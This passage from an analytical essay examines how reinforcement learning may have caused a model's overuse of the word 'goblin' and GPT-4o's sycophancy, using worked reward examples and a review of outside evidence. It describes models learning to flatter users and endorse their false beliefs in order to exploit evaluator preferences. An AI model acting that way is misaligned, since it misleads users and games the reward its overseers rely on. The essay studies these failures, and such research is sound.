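OpenAI writes that it unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors with creatures. If so, the reward itself was wrong. But OpenAI's comparison doesn't prove that it rewarded the metaphors, because replies with goblins may score higher for another reason. In the following invented example, the reward depends only on whether a reply is playful.

| Style | Share of replies | Reward | Replies with "goblin" |
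|---|---|---|---|
| Playful | 20% | 0.8 | 10% |
| Plain | 80% | 0.5 | 1% |

Replies with "goblin" score 0.71 on average and the others 0.56, although the word itself adds nothing to the score. Training would make playful replies more common, and if every reply became playful, the share with "goblin" would rise from 2.8% to 10%. A rise in mentions therefore doesn't prove that the word received credit. A better test is to replace "goblin" with an ordinary word in the same reply and score both versions, much as Tiwari and colleagues rephrased solutions to test their reward models. OpenAI doesn't mention such a test in its account.

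If the reward did favour the word itself, a critic would have taught the model the habit faster. Suppose that at some point in a reply the model chooses "goblin" 10% of the time, and the final reward then averages 0.66, compared with 0.60 after any other choice. The value before the choice is 0.606, so a perfect critic at λ = 0 gives "goblin" an advantage of +0.054 every time. With one score per reply, the average advantage is the same, but everything else in the reply adds noise. If that noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, the model needs about 55 replies containing the word before the average advantage is two standard errors above zero.

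If the word "goblin" only accompanied a playful style and did not itself raise the score, it could become more common within playful replies only through chance, a biased estimator or shared parameters, like useless text in a chain of reasoning. Better token-level credit would help with the first two, but a real critic might not provide it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that the actor and critic of agents trained in simulated environments learned different proxy goals, so a critic can make its own systematic errors in assigning value.

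Either way, no division of the score within a reply can measure overuse. OpenAI notes that a single "little goblin" could be harmless or even charming. The problem was that the word recurred across many replies, which a reward that scores one reply at a time cannot measure. Perfect token-level credit under the Nerdy prompt also would not have prevented the spread to other personalities, because the parameters would still have been shared and the replies would still have been reused.

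The GPT-4o incident is more clearly a case of a wrong reward. OpenAI attributes it to users sometimes preferring agreeable replies, in which case the praise itself raises the score. If users who gave a thumbs-up to a correct answer that opened with praise were rewarding only the answer, the credit given to the praise would average out. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a false belief that the user has revealed. Someone who holds the belief has little reason to mark such a reply down, so a model can learn to exploit this kind of error. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the incident similarly distinguishes exploiting the quirks of human evaluators from improving the replies.

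Flattery also raises a problem of credit over time, because OpenAI wanted long-term satisfaction but rewarded immediate approval, and the harm from flattery may appear only after many conversations. One could treat each thumbs-up as a biased early prediction of long-term satisfaction, like a critic's value. Correcting that bias requires information about what happens later, but Han and colleagues warn that very long-term signals, such as whether a user keeps using the chatbot, can be much harder to predict from individual replies.

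Splitting the reward by behaviour may be more useful here than splitting it by token. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a model that predicts several named behaviours over different periods instead of one reaction. Developers still have to decide which behaviours to name, but they can then see which one is raising the score and penalise it instead of rewarding it.

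### What outsiders could check

Outside evidence confirms the rise in goblin mentions but reveals little about its cause. Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, found more creature words in its own traffic, according to a statement in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a LessWrong post published before OpenAI's explanation. The post also reports its own small tests, with ten attempts per question for each model. GPT-5.5 never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure, and it always named a giraffe when asked for a creature that starts with G.

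*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* takes these results as evidence that training on human feedback was not the cause, and leans towards explaining the behaviour as a state that coding personas sometimes bring out. The tests were too small to support this. If a word appears in 1% of replies, ten attempts will miss it about 90% of the time, and one-word answers leave no room for metaphors.

A later essay, *The goblins are the paperclips*, argues that people noticed this habit only because it was a single, searchable noun. Changes in how a model frames an ambiguous question or how often it uses a tool would be much harder to spot. It infers that the effects of rewards probably spread to other contexts more often than anyone has noticed. That is plausible, but one easily noticed case can't show how often this happens.

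OpenAI's investigation of itself is the public's only source on the causes of both incidents. OpenAI calls its explanation of the GPT-4o incident an early assessment and does not give the weights of the rewards involved. Its goblin report omits the size of the score difference and any results for a model trained after the repairs. Outsiders did examine OpenAI's analysis of a different training problem, in which graders had accidentally scored some models' written reasoning. Redwood Research mostly agreed with that analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

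Even after such a review, OpenAI would need a controlled experiment to separate the possible causes of the goblins. It would have to train the same model once without the Nerdy reward, and once with that reward but without any reused replies that mention the creatures.
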